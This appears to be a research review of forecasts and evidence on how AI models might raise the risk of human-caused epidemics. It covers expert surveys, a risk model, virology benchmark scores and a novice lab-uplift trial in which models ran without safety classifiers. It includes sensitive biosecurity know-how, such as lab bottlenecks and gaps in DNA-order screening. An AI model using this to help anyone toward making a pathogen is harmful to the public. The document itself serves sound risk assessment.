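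The other group concerned synthetic DNA and RNA, which companies make to order from a genetic sequence and mail to the customer. In the scenario, the major economies would require these companies to check who their customers were and whether their orders were suspicious. This would obstruct attackers wherever they got their advice, including from a textbook or a colleague.

The median expert forecast a baseline risk of 0.3% for an epidemic in 2028, rising to 1.25% if half of non-experts could make the virus, but only 0.4% if governments and companies had also adopted both groups of measures. In these forecasts, the measures remove about nine-tenths of the increase. They also bring the risk close to the baseline in the 10% scenario.

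The comparison with the baseline probably slightly overstates how much of AI's effect the safeguards cancel, because screening DNA orders would also prevent some attacks that did not involve AI. If screening reduced the risk without the new capability from 0.3% to 0.2%, for example, the capability would still double the risk, from 0.2% to 0.4%. To measure how much of AI's effect remains, forecasters would also need to estimate the risk with the safeguards but without the capability. A government deciding whether to adopt the safeguards has less need of this estimate, because it can compare 1.25% with 0.4% directly.

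That direct comparison is hard to interpret because forecasters may have treated the safeguards partly as a sign of other precautions. If all the major economies had agreed to regulate DNA synthesis by 2028, they would probably also be spending more on disease surveillance and giving biological threats more attention from the police and intelligence services. A forecaster who had this in mind would give a lower risk estimate than the safeguards alone could justify. It is also unclear what it means for AI to have "enabled" half of all non-experts if the public cannot get the relevant help from a model. The most sensible interpretation is that the models have the ability and the safeguards limit who can use it, but some participants may have assumed that the knowledge had already spread.

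The institute's short list of key findings attributes the fall to 0.4% to protection against jailbreaks and a legal duty to screen DNA orders. Only its fuller account of the question also mentions closed weights. The 0.4% forecast seems to assume a ban on publishing the weights of frontier models, which is a much more controversial policy than the other two. Someone who read only the short list could conclude that companies need only improve their filters while governments regulate DNA suppliers.

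The 0.4% forecast assumed safeguards across the whole industry, which were not in place when the study appeared in July 2025. TIME reported that the law did not require DNA companies to screen the sequences they received, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were making their own efforts to stop their models from answering requests for help with a bioweapon. The 0.4% was therefore an estimate of what the risk could be with industry-wide safeguards, not of the risk at the time.

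### The case for the results and the objections to them

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, the institute's announcement on a forum for effective altruists, describes the study as a systematic assessment of what experts believe. The survey supports this modest claim well, but it is harder to say whether the experts' beliefs are good evidence about the risk itself.

TIME cautioned that forecasting is inexact, especially for very rare events, and that the participants had misjudged the speed of AI progress. The authors answered that the results as a whole were still worrying, even if readers were somewhat sceptical of the exact numbers. Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, said only that near-term AI capabilities "could meaningfully increase the risk of a human-caused epidemic".

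The experts' answer is fairly robust to the difficulty of forecasting rare events. If every expert's estimates were ten times too high, both the 0.3% and the 1.5% would be wrong, but the ratio between them would not change. A general tendency to overestimate or underestimate small risks would therefore distort the two figures more than it would weaken the conclusion that AI would raise the risk.

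The survey's format may have inflated the experts' conditional forecasts. Participants estimated the same risk under thirteen different assumptions about AI. Being asked repeatedly suggests that AI ought to matter, and someone who begins with 0.3% may feel that giving the same answer thirteen times would look careless. The institute's earlier experiment with odds and percentages had shown how much the form of a question can affect estimates of small probabilities. Including a scenario that should not affect epidemic risk, such as AI winning a chess tournament, would help measure this effect. If the median forecast rose in that scenario too, the other increases would deserve less weight.

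The experts' mistake about the speed of AI progress does not by itself refute their conditional forecasts, but it may affect what those forecasts measure. An expert who thinks AI is a decade away from matching a team of virologists may picture a far more powerful system than o3, and her 1.5% would then be an estimate of the danger from that system.

Seth Donoughe, a co-author and a research scientist at SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, gave the reason for expecting a test score to matter. Biologists have long been able to modify viruses, but safety experts have considered troubleshooting a major obstacle for terrorists without that training. Donoughe told TIME that AI could make the necessary expertise "accessible to many, many more people". His argument assumes that the test measures the help a beginner needs in the lab. He is also not independent, since his own team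 had tested the AI models. The forecasters did not know about those tests when they answered, so the results cannot have influenced them.

TIME's headline was that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. In the print version, Perrigo (2025), in *In the Loop*, compared the current risk with the risk "just a year ago". The survey does not support that comparison, because the 0.3% is a baseline for 2028, not an estimate of the risk in 2024. TIME also called the 0.4% the risk of an "AI-enabled pandemic", but it covers every human-caused epidemic above the threshold, including those in which AI plays no part.

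The institute told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again to find out whether their estimates had risen as they had said they would, and that this would take months.

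## A calculation from AI test results to epidemic risk, 2025

The experts on the panel could reach their figures by any method, so readers can learn little from the medians about what they assumed. Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), instead built a model in which each assumption is a separate number that readers can change in an online calculator. His report is dated only 2025, but it cites a preprint from September of that year, so he finished it after the panel study came out and some months after o3 matched the virologists.

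The model covers only lone-wolf attacks, defined as those by one to five people who take no direction from a state or terrorist organization. It counts only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people within three years. He chose lone wolves partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves more room for AI to make a difference. Because the model leaves out states and larger groups, he suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the biological risk from such AI.

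### The six inputs

The model multiplies six numbers to get expected deaths per year. Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in wet-lab biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. The last two are the same for all three groups. These are his figures for the STEM graduates, with the ranges he is 90% confident in.

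| Input | Estimate | 90% range | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means to try | 20 million | 10–40 million | 4 |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 1% | 0.1–4% | 40 |
| Share of those who could also succeed outside one | 26% | 10–70% | 7 |
| People who would try, per million per year | 0.03 | 0.003–0.3 | 100 |
| Chance that an attack starts an epidemic | 20% | 10–40% | 4 |
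| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 0.1–10 million | 100 |

The first input has the best evidence. Righetti took US degree statistics, added up the graduating classes still of working age, removed people who could not afford the equipment and scaled the result to the world. This gave about 150,000 biologists with doctorates, 20 million STEM graduates and 200 million others.

Experts disagreed strongly about the second input, the share of people who could make a virus. In 2024, Rose and colleagues asked 12 experts, who put novices' chances at 0–5%. The panel's answers implied about 1% for STEM graduates, and a rough calculation from error rates in other technical work, such as surgery, gave 0.02%. Righetti settled on 1% for the graduates and 20% for the biologists.

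Both figures allow for people giving up. He estimates that about a third of would-be attackers who put in one month of effort would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. According to the panel's median answers, 63% of the STEM graduates who succeed today would be willing to spend at least a year on it. AI would therefore need to help beginners succeed within three to six months to raise the total by much.

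The third input accounts for obstacles that a laboratory trial leaves out, such as police attention and the screening of DNA orders. He estimated it from reference classes (sets of past events similar enough to suggest a rate), including terrorists' attempts to obtain unconventional weapons and 23 high-value robberies. He raised the estimate because people who can make a virus are probably more capable than average. His text gives the adjusted figure for novices as 50%, while his tables give 26% or 33%. The 26% comes closest to reproducing his totals. His summary tables also label this row as the share who would be caught, although he uses it in the calculation as the share who succeed.

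The fourth input, the number of people who would try, is the hardest to estimate. One database lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. Righetti's colleague Rose Hadshar judged that about two STEM graduates in past cases might have chosen an epidemic pathogen if they could have made one. From this, Righetti derived a rate of 0.01 attempts per million people per year. A comparison with attempts to assassinate American presidents gave about 0.1, and he chose 0.03 for STEM graduates and 0.3 for biologists. Public records may miss most attempts. For the poison ricin, they show about one American case every three years, but some specialists he spoke to believed there were more than ten a year.

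For the fifth input, he multiplied a 40% chance that some known pathogen could cause an epidemic by a 50% chance that the attacker would choose it and an 80% chance that it would then spread. The product is 16%, which he rounded to 20%. Estimates of deaths come from the history of natural epidemics.

The panel's survey supplied evidence for most of these inputs, but Righetti gave it little weight on two. Respondents estimated that between 1 and 100 biologists per million would try, which he treated as an upper bound because some answers seemed unreasonably high to him. Answers about whether an attack would start an epidemic split into two clusters, and some respondents had misunderstood the question.

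### The main scenario

The main scenario assumes that AI passes two thresholds and that no new safeguards are added. First, in a randomized trial, the share of STEM graduates who can make influenza virus within three months is 10 percentage points higher with AI. Second, graduates using AI write attack plans that a panel of national security judges scores at 7 out of 9 on average. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

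Righetti raised the graduates' chance of laboratory success from 1% to 11%, the biologists' from 20% to 40% and everyone else's from 0.1% to 1%. He also doubled the number of graduates and others who would try, reasoning that people are more willing to attempt something they expect to work. Multiplying his central estimates gives the following.

| Group | Able to carry out an attack | With AI | Yearly chance of an attack | With AI |
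|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with doctorates | 20,000 | 40,000 | 0.60% | 1.2% |
| STEM graduates | 52,000 | 572,000 | 0.16% | 3.4% |
| Others | 52,000 | 520,000 | 0.05% | 1.0% |
| Total | 124,000 | 1,132,000 | 0.81% | 5.7% |

One attack in five starts an epidemic, so the yearly risk rises from 0.16% to 1.1%. Righetti's totals differ slightly because he reported the median of 100,000 runs with randomly drawn inputs. In his results, the number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000 and the yearly risk from 0.15% to 1.05%, which his abstract rounds to 1.0%. The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because biologists account for about three-quarters of the risk today and AI helps them least.

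The median estimate of expected deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At $8.75 million per life, the extra 12,000 deaths are equivalent to about $100 billion. Righetti notes that this would count as "severe harm" under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, because the term covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people. The average outcome would be worse than the median because a few simulated epidemics are enormous. If the results follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), as most of his inputs do, the averages would be about four times the medians.

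AI's help with planning does not change any number in the model. Righetti assumed that the newly capable graduates would be less competent on average than those who can make a virus today, and so more likely to fail outside the laboratory, but that the planning help would roughly offset this. The model therefore doesn't show how much the second threshold matters by itself.

In a further scenario, AI can also help discover new viruses. The yearly risk rises slightly further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000 because the epidemics are deadlier.

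### Which inputs move the result most

If only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises, from 1% to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only the number of graduates who would try rises, from 0.03 to 1 per million, expected deaths stay below 33,000 a year. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. A laboratory trial can measure the success rate, but no AI test measures how many graduates would try.

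Nearly half of the increase in risk in the main scenario comes from the untested assumption that willingness doubles. If AI made people more capable but no more willing, the risk would reach about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. The doubling is plausible, but the trial result would provide no evidence for it.

Applying the trial result to the model is also difficult because trial participants work for three months, while Righetti estimates that only about a third of attackers who put in one month would go on for three. A 10-point gain among those who stay would be a gain of about 3 points among all who start, unless AI also made them more persistent or helped those who continue for longer. With a 3-point gain for the graduates and everything else unchanged, the risk would again be about 0.7%. If the doubling of willingness were also removed, the risk would be about 0.5%, or three times the baseline.

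If the number of biologists who would try were 1 per million, the bottom of the range from the panel's survey, the baseline would be about 0.44% and the risk with AI about 1.7%. Both are higher than Righetti's figures, but the ratio between them falls from seven to just under four. So if today's danger comes mainly from trained scientists, the total risk is higher, but AI that helps beginners would increase it by a smaller factor.

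### The review by experts and superforecasters

Righetti had six subject experts and five superforecasters check the model in March and April 2025. He picked experts with differing published views, among them Rocco Casagrande, who owns the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and Kathleen Vogel, who wrote the book "Phantom menace or looming danger?" on biological risk. He paid the experts $1,000 and the superforecasters $400, and advised them to spend about five hours on the task.

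The reviewers read a draft of his reasoning, then gave a low and a high value for each input. They saw the calculator's results for these values but could give different final estimates. They then saw a summary of everyone's answers and could revise their own. Figures in brackets are 90% ranges. For the reviewers, each range runs from the median of their low estimates to the median of their high estimates.

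| Estimate | Baseline yearly risk | With AI | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–13%) | 7 |
| All eleven reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 6 |
| The six experts | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 3 |

Some reviewers' ranges for the same input did not overlap. Uncertainty also grew as the model moved further from measurable facts. The typical reviewer's range covered a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the risk of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths. The eleven reviewers' combined estimate rose from 2,000 deaths a year (100–68,000) to 8,000 (550–250,000).

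The experts' median estimate of the risk tripled, but their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Nothing in the scenario makes an epidemic less deadly, so the mismatch probably arose because the two medians came from different experts. With only six experts, one or two answers can move a median a lot, so the gap between a threefold and a sevenfold increase is weak evidence that the experts and Righetti disagree.

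The reviewers had read Righetti's estimates before giving their own, so the similarity of their medians to his is weaker support for his estimates than it appears. Righetti acknowledges this risk of anchoring and says he accepted it to give reviewers more detail than the panel had received. The abstract on his GovAI web page differs from the one in the report. It gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 expected deaths, and those probabilities match the reviewers' medians rather than his own.

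### The model and the panel compared

The panel's fivefold increase, from 0.3% to 1.5%, falls between the six experts' threefold increase and Righetti's sevenfold increase. But the panel's figures also cover accidents and attacks by states, and include only epidemics with more than about 100,000 deaths. If lone wolves account for 0.15 percentage points of the panel's 0.3%, and AI raises only their share, by Righetti's factor of seven, the total becomes 1.2%, or four times the baseline. That is still a little too high, because some of Righetti's epidemics would be too small for the panel to count.

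This is very close to the panel's 1.25% for AI that enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but the panel's scenario is far more extreme than his. If half of STEM graduates can make the virus and his other settings stay the same, his model gives about 3.6% a year from lone wolves alone. The panel's experts may have expected many more of the new virus-makers to fail outside the laboratory or to have no wish to attack. Alternatively, they may not have worked through the scenario's consequences in this way, as their similar figure for a written test suggests.

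The model and the panel also share people and evidence, so their rough agreement is much less reassuring than agreement between two independent teams would be. Righetti co-authored the Forecasting Research Institute's panel study, used its answers as evidence for his inputs, and took his superforecasters from its best respondents. His GovAI staff page, *Luca Righetti*, also lists the laboratory trial of novices among his publications. The model and the panel may also have the same blind spots. An article in TIME criticizes the field for treating the "lone wolf virus terrorist" as the most serious threat and neglecting others.

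A score on the Virology Capabilities Test cannot go into the model directly. To use o3's score, someone would first have to estimate how many more beginners could make a virus with o3's help.

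## Which AI milestones were reached, and when, 2025–2026

Of the milestones, AI has most clearly reached the one on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio, the non-profit where the panel study's co-author Seth Donoughe works, designed the test to measure help that textbooks rarely give. When an experiment fails, a virologist often has to interpret an ambiguous image and choose a next step using knowledge picked up from colleagues.

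### How SecureBio built the test

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. All had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and they averaged nearly six years. Other experts reviewed and edited each question double-blind, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image. SecureBio excluded general molecular and cell biology and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous. The questions cover standard methods that researchers use every day, some of which would also help someone make a dangerous virus.

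Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing succeeds about once in 16 tries with four statements and about once in 1,000 with ten.

For a human comparison, SecureBio gave virologists only questions in the areas they had named as their expertise. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except an LLM or a colleague. The virologists averaged 22.1%.

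| | Score on the VCT | Share of virologists it outperformed in their own specialties |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Average virologist | 22.1% | – |

The right-hand column is the fairer comparison, because the models' scores cover the whole test, while the virologists' average covers the parts they knew best. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models ten times each and found that o3 also scored about twice as high as expert virologists on the questions without images.

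One misjudged statement makes the whole answer wrong, so small differences in knowledge produce large differences in score. If every question had six statements and errors were independent, a virologist who judged 78% of statements correctly would score about 22%, and a model that judged 87% correctly would score about 43%. So o3 may have had a fairly modest advantage on each statement, even though its score was twice as high.

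### The comparison with five teams

These results did not settle whether AI had reached the panel's milestone of matching the best of five teams. Individual virologists were at a disadvantage because they could not consult colleagues, as members of a team can. A virologist at SecureBio recalls regularly asking several colleagues for advice during a doctorate, and describes the test as a simulation of that experience.

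SecureBio's explanation for the low individual scores also suggests that teams should do better. The correct answer to each question is the view a few virologists agreed on, and individuals were worse at finding that view alone than SecureBio expected. SecureBio thinks the models do well because their training data contain the views of many specialists. If so, a team could partly reproduce this advantage by pooling what its members know.

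Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant in March 2025 to measure how a group of experts performed on the test. The foundation reasoned that a group's performance puts new models' abilities in context. The panel had finished answering a month before the grant.

The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then found that o3 could match the top team, a result they date to April 2025. The institute's summary doesn't give the teams' scores, so readers cannot tell how close the match was. It also doesn't give the number of virologists in each team or the number of questions they answered.

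Choosing the best of five teams raises the standard slightly, because the winner is partly lucky. If five teams each answered 100 questions, with a 35% chance of getting each one right, the best team would score about 40% on average. If the teams differed in skill, the best score would be higher still. About one virologist in 17 outscored o3 in their own specialty, so a strong team might well include such a person.

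The chart of predicted dates concerns when AI would outperform the top team, but the institute reported only that o3 could match it. Read strictly, the milestone in the chart may not have been reached by April 2025. The 1.5% risk estimate was conditional only on AI matching the top team, so that condition was met either way.

### How far off the predicted dates were

Most participants expected AI to reach the virology milestone after 2030, more than five years away. It did so within a few months, about two months after the last participant answered, so their forecasts were off by at least five years.

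A forecaster who expects a milestone in 2031 may still allow some chance that it will come much sooner. Suppose that in January 2025 she gave it an even chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and the same chance of arriving each month if it had not already arrived. That implies about a 3% chance by April 2025 and a 13% chance by the end of March 2026, when the quarter specified in the conditional question ended. Someone who expected progress to speed up would have given lower chances. The 13% is below 20%, the most that a single forecaster could consistently give under the panel's two risk figures. The dates and risk estimates are therefore consistent with each other, although AI progress proved the dates wrong almost at once.

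Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to score higher than the median virologist. By the time the forecasters were answering, a publicly available version of Claude outscored three-quarters of virologists in their own specialties. SecureBio did not publish these comparisons until April 2025, so the forecasters had no published scores to show them how capable AI already was.

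Virologists were also unlikely to find this out through their own work. SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had helped build the test whether an AI model that matched their performance would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but all of them said they did not currently use LLMs in their work. If the panel's laboratory scientists had similar habits, many of them were forecasting the progress of a tool they hardly used.

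Overestimating virologists could have caused part of the error. To predict when AI would match the top team, forecasters had to guess both AI's score and the team's. SecureBio itself was surprised by how poorly individual experts scored. A forecaster who expected the best team to score 80% might have judged the pace of AI correctly and still gotten the date wrong, so o3's result would give her less reason to conclude that AI was advancing faster than she had thought.

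### Long written questions about biological threats

The institute also considered it likely that AI had already performed strongly on long written questions about creating biological threats. Its summary gives no date or score for this result.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published in January 2024, is an early study of this kind. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university course in biology, and randomly assigned the members of each group to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. The tasks covered every stage of creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and that of the students' by 0.25, but neither difference was statistically significant. The panel's scenario concerned how well AI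 answers such questions by itself, which is an easier standard to meet than improving people's answers.

Newer models answer difficult written biology questions much better than specialists do. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the AI company Reflection's first open-weight model, released that November, with 12 other open-weight models on several SecureBio tests. One of them, World-Class Biology, has 96 free-response questions about research scenarios. Biologists with doctorates averaged less than 14%. Beam scored 37.9%, and the best model, Kimi K3, scored 47.9%.

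These scores are less reliable than the VCT results because they depend on judging whether a written answer is right. Reflection used three of the 13 AI models being compared as a jury, so each helped grade its own answers. However, the jury had reference explanations and rubrics written by experts to work from. The questions cover advanced biology in general, so the scores make it more plausible that AI has reached the panel's milestone, but they don't test whether it has.

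### Beginners with AI on computer-based tasks

In a study published in February 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested whether people with little training can use such models to solve biology problems. They gave beginners problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest, and compared those who could use several AI models with those who had only the internet.

Ten people without a scientific background, such as graduates in English or philosophy, did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with scientific or technical training and some programming experience did the longer tasks, each working either only with AI or only without it.

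| Task set | Beginners with internet only | Beginners with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| DNA design on a computer | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

Overall, the study reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.5 times as high.

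AI helped on seven of the eight task sets. The exception was Long-Form Virology, a design exercise separate from the panel's long written questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI made no difference there because they had given every participant the published paper containing the method. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is weak evidence in either direction.

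Beginners with AI scored higher than the average virologist on the VCT, but much lower than o3 alone. The typical participant would probably have scored higher by copying o3's answer to every question. Most tried to check the models' answers, but Zhang and colleagues found that those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. As the models improve, beginners may gain simply by trusting them, which would make the gap between the models' scores and their users' scores temporary.

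The size of the benefit is uncertain. Only ten people took the VCT, and some participants had experience evaluating language models, which ordinary beginners lack. Participants also knew whether they had AI, so their expectations may have affected their effort. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study, so the results are for models from mid-2025.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. The evidence for this is weaker than the percentage makes it appear, because much of the material was standard laboratory knowledge that a well-designed filter should allow. Participants who mentioned no refusals may not have asked for anything the models were trained to refuse.

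The study is mainly relevant to the virology milestone, because it shows that a model can give an untrained person some of the knowledge the test measures. It does not show that AI has reached either of the influenza milestones, which require beginners to make living virus in a laboratory, since all of the study's tasks took place on a computer. Zhang and colleagues call the effect on physical laboratory work an urgent open question.

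### Virology scores in 2026

SecureBio released a revised version of the VCT in July 2026 with 279 questions, 107 of them without images. The original had 322 questions, 101 of them without images. SecureBio therefore also added or changed questions rather than only deleting them, so scores on the two versions are not strictly comparable.

Reflection ran its 13 open-weight models three times each, without tools, on the questions that have no images. Experts scored 21.1% on these questions. The best model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, about 2.7 times the expert score. On the older questions without images, o3 scored about twice as high as the experts. Inkling 1T scored 55.5%, Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52%, and Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.6 scored 50.5%.

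SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test is closer to the danger that the panel was asked about, because it covers laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts selected as potential weapons. Beginners had also taken this test in the study by Zhang and colleagues. On the July 2026 version, the 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%, with Beam scoring highest. The median expert scored below 31% on questions matched to their own field.

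Anyone can download these models, whereas in its forecasts with safeguards the panel assumed that developers kept the most capable ones proprietary. Proprietary models may well be stronger than the ones Reflection tested, but by November 2026 at least six downloadable models scored more than twice as high as experts on virology questions.

Neither the institute nor SecureBio appears to have repeated the team comparison with newer models, but there is little reason to expect a different result.

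### What AI developers declared

Developers have also announced when their own models might have become dangerous, but their thresholds differ from the panel's milestones. Anthropic's threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Neither threshold is a test score or a percentage of successful beginners, so either company's announcement cannot show that AI has reached one of the panel's milestones.

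In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) measures, which add protection against theft of the model's weights and against misuse for making biological weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold requiring these measures, though it had not concluded that it had. According to Zhang and colleagues, one reason was a set of internal trials in which AI gave beginners notable help with acquiring biological weapons. They also criticize earlier trials of this kind for having as few as eight to ten participants. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) explains the company's general concern that abilities useful to scientists can also help people who want to do harm.

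OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biology. It too described this as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe biological harm. *AI and biological risk*, a forum post about when models will cross such thresholds, calls the companies' reports on Claude 4 and GPT-5 the most thorough published evaluations of the risk.

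*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary on that year's International AI Safety Report, describes 2025 as a fundamental shift in AI's relationship with biological research. The companies' announcements support a more limited conclusion. A careful developer should act before the evidence is clear, because waiting for proof could mean releasing a dangerous model, but forecasters judging whether AI has reached a milestone have no such reason to err towards yes.

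Anthropic's testing in 2026 produced clearer evidence about people with training. In a trial reported in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet when they wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Graders considered none of the plans fully viable. None of the four milestones in the institute's summary concerns trained biologists, although in Righetti's model such biologists account for about three-quarters of today's lone-wolf risk.

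In November 2026, Reflection reached a more reassuring conclusion about Beam, rating its effect on the risk from biological weapons as "Limited" even though the model had scored far above experts on virology and had come first on the test about dangerous pathogens. The rating may be consistent with those scores, since a developer may reasonably judge that one more open model adds little risk when others of similar ability are already available. But the same reasoning would apply to each new model, and the total risk could rise considerably without any single release appearing to matter.

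Many of these assessments rely partly on the VCT. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists it among the three public tests that developers use most. According to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in their model reports or risk policies. SecureBio still considers it an open question how much a change in test scores changes real-world risk.

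### The panel's milestones in December 2026

The evidence on the influenza milestones comes mainly from a laboratory trial in which about 5% of beginners with AI completed the core tasks. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict the results of this trial. The table covers the four milestones that the institute described in words.

| Milestone | When the panel expected it | Status | Evidence |
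|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best of five virology teams on the VCT | After 2030 | Met by April 2025 | o3 matched the top team |
| AI performs strongly on long written questions about biological threats | Probably 2030–2040 | Likely met by July 2025 | The institute's judgement, with no published score in its summary |
| AI enables 10% of non-experts to make living influenza virus | Probably 2030–2040 | Not met with mid-2025 models; untested with newer ones | About 5% of beginners with AI completed the trial's core tasks |
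| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make living influenza virus | Probably 2030–2040 | Not met with mid-2025 models; untested with newer ones | The same trial |

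## The laboratory trial and the predictions made before it, 2025–2026

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the laboratory trial of beginners in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026. The trial was meant to measure uplift, meaning how much better people do with an AI model than with the internet alone. Active Site randomly chose which participants could use AI, so any difference between the groups should come from AI or luck. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the trial as the largest and longest of its kind.

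### How the trial worked

Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates. Half studied a biological subject, about a third studied another science or technical subject, and the rest came from the humanities and other fields. After everyone had four hours of general training in using LLMs, Active Site randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. They then had eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August, to work through 39 four-hour sessions.

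The AI group could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, the model that had matched the top virology team. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added when they came out in August. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured how much they could help a beginner without those safeguards, which may be more than a member of the public could get from them. The internet group had search engines, textbooks and YouTube, and Active Site blocked every AI tool it knew of. Nobody in either group could ask another person for advice.

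The trial's three core tasks were cell culture (growing human cells), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. Together they model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, as a warm-up, and measuring RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it passed.

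Participants made a harmless virus that cannot multiply by itself. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, notes that this virus is generally considered easier to make than influenza. A high success rate would therefore have been only indirect evidence that AI had reached an influenza milestone, but a low one is fairly strong evidence that it had not.

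### The results

Before the trial began, Active Site registered its main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The table compares the results with the success rates the designers assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

| Core task | Assumed, internet only | Result, internet only | Assumed, with AI | Result, with AI |
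|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The designers had expected AI to help most with cloning, the only task on which the AI group did worse. They had also greatly underestimated how hard cloning and virus production would be for beginners, with or without AI. The AI group did slightly better on the two other tasks, measuring liquids (82% versus 78%) and measuring RNA (10% versus 7%).

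Cell culture shows the clearest sign of a benefit. The AI group had a success rate of 68.8%, against 55.3% for the control group, and succeeded about six days earlier on average. The difference in success rates has a P value of 0.059, so if AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about 6% of the time. Hong and colleagues tested four individual tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect and the tasks were independent, the chance of at least one P value this low would be about 22%. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025), but excluding people after randomization weakens its protection against bias.

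Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who completes the fifth step must have completed the first four, so a group that starts ahead will tend to stay ahead. The result does suggest that AI helped people get started. Many beginners never got as far as choosing materials, and AI seems to have reduced that number.

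### What so few successes can and cannot rule out

The risk ratio, which is the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's, was 0.79. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The interval is wide because few people in either group succeeded. If two more members of the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18.

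The trial could therefore have missed a large relative benefit. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 successes (17%) for the registered test to find a significant improvement. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They had planned for 90%, but had assumed that many more people would finish.

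The trial is much more informative about absolute success rates. The next table shows the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people for different true success rates with AI.

| True success rate with AI | Chance of four or fewer successes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 66% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 13% | 2% |
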